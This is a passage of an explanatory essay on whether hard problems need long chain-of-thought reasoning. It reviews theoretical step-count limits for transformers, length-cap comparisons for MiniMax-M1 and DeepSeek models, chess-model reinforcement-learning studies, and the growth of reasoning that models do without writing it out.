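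A better method can bring the number of steps much closer to the minimum. Schoolbook multiplication of two *n*-bit numbers takes about *n*² steps, but Amiri and colleagues used the Fourier transform to construct a trace of about *n* log *n* steps. For 1,000-bit numbers, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used a different idealisation, which limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part while the model produces one token. They too found that several tasks need traces that grow in proportion to the length of the input, including deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros and whether a route connects two points in a network. Other tasks need much shorter traces. For example, following *k* pointers through a list takes about *k* steps,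 however long the list is.

The result for counting ones and zeros depends heavily on how the transformer is idealised. In the model that Li and colleagues use, a transformer that is wide and precise enough can find the majority in one pass. Real transformers have limited precision and may never learn such a solution, so we can't tell from either theoretical model what a particular real one will do.

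Tomlinson and colleagues therefore tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on three of these tasks with inputs of up to about 100 items. With reasoning switched off, accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. For tasks like these, a method that makes every trace 30% shorter could keep working at any input size, but a fixed token budget must eventually fail.

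### One long chain against exponentially many short ones

Voting over short answers can't always replace a long chain of thought. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model receives a shuffled list of the links in a network, a starting point and two targets. The model must identify the one target that is connected to the start.

In the simplest case, the network is two separate paths of length *L*. A model that follows the links one at a time reaches the right target in about *L* steps. If it stops after fewer than about half that many, it has no information about which target is right, so it can only guess between the two. A vote over a million such guesses is no more accurate than a single one.

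This argument assumes that each written step reveals only the neighbours of one point, an assumption Mirtaheri and colleagues call a heuristic. They also proved a cruder result about transformers themselves. If the length of each trace stays fixed as the network grows, a vote over any polynomial number of traces does hardly better than guessing. The model can produce all the short traces in parallel, and counting the votes adds only one shallow step, so the whole procedure is still a shallow circuit. This proof also depends on an unproven conjecture about such circuits.

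The exponential gap comes from networks with a series of junctions, where a short and a long route lead from each junction to the next. In a simplified version, a short trace has room only for the shortest route, and the model must guess which way to go at each junction. With ten junctions, it guesses every one correctly once in 1,024 tries. Otherwise it picks a target at random, so its answer is right about 50.05% of the time overall. The table shows how many short traces it would take to be right two times in three.

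| Junctions | Chance that a short trace arrives | Short traces needed with a majority vote | Short traces needed if a checker can spot a complete route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | about 190 | 13 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 195,000 | 415 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 200 billion | about 425,000 |

A single trace with room for the longer routes keeps going, and its length grows only in proportion to the number of junctions. A checker helps a great deal, but the number of short traces needed still doubles with each extra junction.

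The researchers trained four-layer models on networks of this kind, with dead ends added. On the largest networks, models trained on full searches, including wrong turns, always found a valid route, while models trained only on shortest routes never did, because they could not tell which way was short before trying it. Three existing reasoning models with 32 billion parameters needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing on a similar task, although they spent many of those tokens describing their approach. Once traces were long enough, adding votes used computing power better than making the traces longer.

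Mirtaheri and colleagues also applied a simple form of reinforcement learning to a model trained on direct routes, repeatedly training it on its own traces that contained a valid route. After four rounds, the share of valid traces rose from 21% to 92%, and the traces grew longer. Unlike in *e3*, where growth in length depended on updates from wrong answers, this model learned only from successes. Some of those successes were longer than any trace in its original training data because the model had backed out of a wrong turn. The added length clearly helped here, but accuracy also rose at every fixed token budget, so length does not account for the whole gain.

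### How far the minimums apply to real models

Most of these theorems concern the hardest inputs of a given size. Other inputs can be easier. For example, if all 10,000 rearrangements in a list move the last of five objects to the front, the row returns to its original order after every five rearrangements. Since 10,000 is a multiple of five, the row ends in its original order, ABCDE, and a model that notices the pattern can answer without tracing each rearrangement. He and colleagues do address typical inputs, but only for lists of randomly chosen rearrangements. Competition problems, by contrast, have no obvious size *n* to increase, and their authors usually choose them because they have short solutions.

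"Long enough" can also mean very long. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer with *d* layers can decide whether two points are connected in any network with up to

$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

points. For 40 layers that is 1,024 points, and for 60 it is about a million. The construction uses idealised attention, and training might never find it. Still, it shows that a result about what fixed depth cannot do in the limit may not affect problems of ordinary size.

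Models can write much longer traces than a problem requires in theory. He et al. described the rearrangement problem in words, as rotations of an object, and gave it to Qwen3-32B. With only four rotations, the model was right 62% of the time, and its trace began to help only at 512 tokens. A four-layer model trained for the task can combine about 30 rotations in one pass without writing anything. GPT-5.2 could also manage with shorter traces on some tasks. With its built-in reasoning off and an instruction to use 200 words, it was nearly perfect on two of the three tasks set by Tomlinson et al., even at the largest size. On the third, it often refused to count step by step.

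Larger models can do more without a reasoning trace. When He et al. replaced the traces of four reasoning models with filler, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest solved the most. All four had learned to rely on a trace, so training them to answer directly might raise their scores. The experiment removed the whole trace, so it does not show how much shorter the trace could have been without lowering accuracy.

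The theorems about what transformers can compute also assume that every step is correct. If steps can fail, adding more can reduce accuracy, as in Wu, Wang and colleagues' model, in which chains have a best length. In the theory of Nadgir and colleagues, the error of a step with *m* options grows as *m*^(2/*d*), where *d* measures the complexity of the input. If *d* is 4, choosing directly among 1,000 answers gives a relative error of 32. Splitting the choice into three steps with ten options each reduces the total error to 9.5, but splitting it into ten steps with two options each gives 14.

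These minimums apply to the trace a model writes when it is used, not to the rollouts it needs in training. A model could learn from lists of 20 rearrangements to apply one at a time, with rollouts of a few hundred tokens, and then repeat that step 10,000 times on a longer list. The theorems do not address whether it would generalise to the longer list without errors.

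## Do the hardest problems need long reasoning in practice?

Some developers of large models have trained similar models under tighter and looser limits on reasoning length. These comparisons give more practical evidence than the theorems on minimum step counts, which can't show whether a particular olympiad problem takes 5,000 tokens or 50,000. If hard problems need long reasoning, a looser limit should help most on the hardest tests.

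### MiniMax-M1 with 40,000 and 80,000 tokens

The Chinese company MiniMax made such a comparison with a 456-billion-parameter model, described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). MiniMax had already fine-tuned the model on long traces, so it was a thinking base. The company trained it by reinforcement learning with a cap of 40,000 tokens, then continued training that version while raising the cap to 80,000 in steps of 8,000. In the tests, each version could think for as long as its training had allowed.

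| Test | 40,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.0% | 96.8% | 20% |
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% | 86.0% | 16% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1% | 86.8% | 34% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.6% | 76.9% | 9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.3% | 65.0% | 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.2% | 8.4% | 1% |

The second version scored higher on all of these tests, but its gains were not largest on the hardest ones. No score rose by more than 2.7 points except on the logic puzzles. As a share of the wrong answers left to correct, the gains were mostly smaller on harder tests.

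MiniMax also changed more than the cap. It gave the second version more training, using a harder mix of problems after removing those that the first version solved easily. It also altered the loss to keep training stable. Without a run that continued on the harder problems at 40,000 tokens, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the higher cap.

The gains may be small because few responses needed the higher cap. The average response on AIME and LiveCodeBench grew to just over 20,000 tokens, about half the first cap. MiniMax decided when to raise the cap partly by checking whether the longest 1% of responses were getting close to it.

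Many of those longest responses were probably failures, and some of the added length was useless. MiniMax found that wrong responses lengthened much faster than right ones and often reached the length limit first. Late in each stage, the ends of responses became garbled. MiniMax also stopped any response once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 99%, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

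*MiniMax-M1* nevertheless takes the joint rise of accuracy and length during training as a sign that longer reasoning matters. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 68% to 80% as responses grew longer. This evidence has the same weakness as R1-Zero's two curves.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives both scores and token counts for a similar pair of models. DeepSeek trained the standard model, V3.2, with a length penalty to keep costs down, and an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty.

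| Test | V3.2 | Tokens | Speciale | Tokens | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% | 16,000 | 96.0% | 23,000 | 42% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5% | 19,000 | 99.2% | 27,000 | 89% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2% | 18,000 | 94.4% | 25,000 | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3% | 16,000 | 88.7% | 27,000 | 32% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 7,000 | 85.7% | 16,000 | 19% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 78.3% | 27,000 | 84.5% | 45,000 | 29% |
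| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% | 21,000 | 30.6% | 35,000 | 7% |

Speciale did better than V3.2 on every test and wrote 1.4 to 2.3 times as much. The longest responses were on Codeforces, a programming contest site, where Speciale reached a rating of 2,701 using 77,000 tokens per problem, while V3.2 reached 2,386 using 42,000.

Again, the models differed in more than the length penalty. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning, with extra data and rewards for mathematical proofs, while V3.2 also had to learn to use tools and follow human preferences. Speciale's narrower training would probably have improved its mathematics even under the old penalty. Running Speciale with V3.2's token budget would show how much of its lead depends on length, but DeepSeek reports no such test.

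These lengths seem to depend on the model as well as the problem. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that DeepSeek tested for comparison, scored 83.3% on IMOAnswerBench with 18,000 tokens, nearly matching Speciale's score with 45,000. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 37.7% with 15,000 tokens, well above Speciale's score with 35,000. The two models divide text into tokens somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in token counts.

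Models also fail some hard problems even when they have plenty of room to reason. With a method for checking and improving its proofs, Speciale earned full marks on five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and no marks on the sixth. Humanity's Last Exam requires specialist knowledge, and a model that lacks a fact often can't reason its way to it, so longer thinking doesn't necessarily improve results on a hard test.

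### DeepSeek-V4 at three levels of effort

Many recent models let the user choose how much they think. *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) gives scores for two models, each at three settings. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, with a different length penalty and context window for each setting. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. The tests allowed 8,000 tokens of context in the "Non-think" setting, 128,000 in "High" and 384,000 in "Max".

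These are the results for the larger model, V4-Pro. Apex is a set of competition problems that earlier models mostly failed, and SimpleQA-Verified consists of short factual questions.

| Test | Non-think | High | Max | Fall in wrong answers, High to Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 20% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% | 9% |
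| IMOAnswerBench | 35.3% | 88.0% | 89.8% | 15% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% | 22% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% | 5% |
| Apex | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% | 15% |

DeepSeek concludes that Max does better than High on the most challenging tasks. Max scored 10.9 percentage points higher than High on Apex, compared with 1.2 points higher on HMMT. But High already scored 94% on HMMT, so Max could gain at most 6 points there. Max eliminated a slightly smaller share of High's wrong answers on Apex than on HMMT. Because percentage points favour hard tests while shares of wrong answers favour easy ones, the claim that harder problems benefit more from longer reasoning depends partly on the measure.

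The largest gain in points came on SimpleQA-Verified, whose factual questions should need few steps of reasoning, so a gain from longer thinking does not show that a problem's solution is long. The model may have used the extra length to recall several possible answers and compare them.

Max also differs from High in its instructions. DeepSeek tells the model to be extremely thorough and to write down every alternative it rejects. On mathematics, DeepSeek also asks V4-Pro for a rigorous proof of the answer. Some of the gain may come from these instructions.

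The gap between Non-think and High is far larger, at 62 points on HMMT. This shows how much the finished model relies on its trace, but not how well a model could do with a short one. DLER's models, for example, kept most of their accuracy on AIME with under 4,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, V4-Pro scored 73.6% without thinking and 80.6% with Max. In these tasks the model can run code and read the results, which may partly replace a written trace.

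A smaller model can also make up for its size by thinking longer. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, while V4-Pro uses 49 billion. Flash at the Max reasoning setting matched or beat Pro at the High setting on several of the hardest tests, including Apex (33.0% against 27.4%) and Humanity's Last Exam (34.8% against 34.5%). How much reasoning a problem needs therefore depends on the model.

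### Fewer tokens for the same score

Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison showed that newer models generally need fewer tokens to match earlier models' scores. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro uses its tokens more efficiently than V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a more recent example from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used substantially fewer output tokens.

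Within one family of models, the best scores on hard tests still tend to come from the longest reasoning. Speciale's outputs were longer than V3.2's on every test, and V4-Pro scored highest on Apex in the setting that allowed the longest reasoning. This pattern does not hold between families, as Gemini's results show. A better underlying model can reach a given score with shorter reasoning, and developers can then use the saved tokens on problems the model previously could not solve.

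To see what reinforcement learning itself changes on hard problems, apart from pretraining, it helps to study models small enough to train many times.

### Wider search before deeper search

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters in three stages. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then to write a reasoning trace before choosing a move, and finally practised on puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if it found every move in a puzzle's solution.

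Each trace is a tree of possible continuations of the game, which branches wherever the player could choose a different move. Because the traces use this structure instead of English, researchers can measure how many alternatives a model's search covers (its width) and how many moves ahead it goes (its depth), which is much harder with ordinary text.

In two runs that Shen and colleagues examined closely, with models of 20 and 50 million parameters, reinforcement learning widened the search but left its maximum depth roughly the same. It also improved the moves in the traces, both the models' own and the replies they predicted from their opponents. The models more often included the correct move in their traces, and more often played the best move they had considered. They still struggled with solutions that required looking more than five moves ahead.

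A model can score higher on long puzzles by choosing each move better, without searching deeper. Suppose a model finds each correct move 80% of the time. It solves 64% of two-move puzzles and 33% of five-move ones. If training raises its accuracy on each move to 90%, the model solves 81% and 59%, respectively. The score rises more on the five-move puzzles because they require more correct moves. A higher score on problems with long solutions therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to plan further ahead.

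The effect of training also varied with difficulty. On easy puzzles, it mostly made correct moves that the model already preferred more likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also made wrong moves more likely. This helps explain why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models.

In terms of the simple model in *e3*, these chess models learned to make more attempts and better ones, but not to carry a single attempt much further. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning kept to the depth of the second-stage examples, which Shen and colleagues built from a pretrained model's continuations. They suggest that examples with deeper, more systematic search might help. Very small models that think only in chess moves may also differ from large ones that reason in words.

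### Reasoning that is not written down

A model can also shorten its chain of thought by doing more of the reasoning internally. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without a written chain of thought as the base model's perplexity falls.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the standard measure of progress in pretraining, so the finding suggests that better pretraining lets a model complete more steps before it has to write anything. A problem that needed a long trace could then need a shorter one, even with no change in reinforcement learning.

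OpenAI has also published perplexity figures for its own models. They changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). If the figures are right, most of the progress in OpenAI's models before 2026 came from training after pretraining, including training on long reasoning, and reasoning that the models don't write out has become more important since. Ord, whose estimates of inference scaling appear above, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test text.

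Better pretraining does not guarantee better short answers. V4-Pro's base model scored higher than V4-Flash's on MATH, 64.5% against 57.4%, but in the Non-think setting Pro scored lower on HMMT, 31.7% against 40.8%. This shows that training after pretraining can outweigh the advantage of a better base model. The comparison doesn't directly test unwritten reasoning, because a model in the Non-think setting can still write steps in its answer.

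Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026), OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before they write each token. This would affect the theoretical limit on what a model can do without a trace, because that limit assumes a fixed amount of sequential computation per token. For example, a model that passed through its 40 layers twice before each token would do as many rounds of computation in 5,000 tokens as a model that passed through them once would do in 10,000.

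Token counts are then no longer a fair measure of how much reasoning a model has done. A newer model might produce half as many tokens because it takes fewer unnecessary steps, or because it does twice as much computation per token. If GPT-6 Astra uses the new architecture, its lower token count on ExploitGym could have either cause.

### Many steps, many failures or hesitation

A model might write a long trace on a hard problem because the solution has many steps, because most of its attempts fail, or because it keeps reconsidering the answer after finding it. These causes can produce traces of the same length, so length alone doesn't show whether the problem needed a long trace.

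Suppose a model averages 20,000 tokens on each of three problems. The first requires 20,000 tokens of calculation. The second takes ten attempts on average, because each 2,000-token attempt has a one in ten chance of success. The model solves the third after 4,000 tokens and spends the other 16,000 checking the answer. The table assumes that the model recognises a right answer and that attempts are independent.

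| | Many steps | Many failures | Hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when forced to answer after 4,000 tokens | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| At least one success in five separate responses of 4,000 tokens | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Shortest successful response without a limit | about 20,000 tokens | about 2,000 tokens | about 20,000 tokens |

Researchers can distinguish these cases by forcing a model to answer early and by drawing several short responses from it, but not by comparing average lengths. A comparison that reports only averages, like the one between V3.2 and Speciale, rules out little more than the possibility that all the added text was needless checking. If it had been, Speciale's scores should not have risen, unless the other changes in its training were responsible.

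There is good evidence that hesitation accounts for some of the text. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning after the first candidate answer adds little accuracy. DeepSeek also found that V3.2 often checked its work redundantly when using software tools, which in some tests filled its 128,000-token context and lowered its score. But on harder problems the first candidate answer also came later, so hesitation is unlikely to be the only reason their traces are long.

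DeepSeek also tested V3.2 on BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires finding obscure facts on the web. The model ran out of context on more than 20% of the questions, which is the clearest sign of repeated failure.

| When the context was nearly full | Score |
|---|---|
| no special treatment | 51.4% |
| replace the history with a summary and continue | 60.2% |
| delete all earlier searches and their results | 67.6% |

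Deleting the model's earlier findings worked better than keeping a summary of them, which suggests that the answer did not depend on a long chain of findings. Most of the deleted history was probably failed searches, and starting over may have helped the model abandon a bad approach. Mathematical reasoning may be different, because a proof depends on its earlier steps in a way that a web search often does not.

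The Markovian Thinker's results are less decisive here. Its model reasoned well with access to only the last few thousand tokens of its trace, but that is enough space to hold either the current state of a long calculation or the start of a new attempt.

The strongest evidence that some solutions really have many steps comes from problems where the steps can be counted, such as the permutation problems of the theory or the chess puzzles that require more than five moves. For competition mathematics, the evidence is indirect, such as the few AIME problems that DLER's shortened 7B model seemed to solve only rarely, even in many tries. This pattern matches the prediction in the first column of the example, though a search in which each attempt builds on earlier failures would produce a similar one. Liu and colleagues also built a version of DLER that tightens the length limit on easy questions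 and loosens it on harder ones, which cut average length by a further 11% to 15%.

Comparing successful responses to the same problem would help separate the remaining explanations. If a model sometimes solves a problem in 3,000 tokens and sometimes in 40,000, the solution is short and the extra tokens are search or hesitation. If every successful response takes at least 30,000 tokens, the model probably needs that many, although a stronger model might not. The published averages for MiniMax-M1, Speciale and DeepSeek-V4 do not include the lengths of individual responses.
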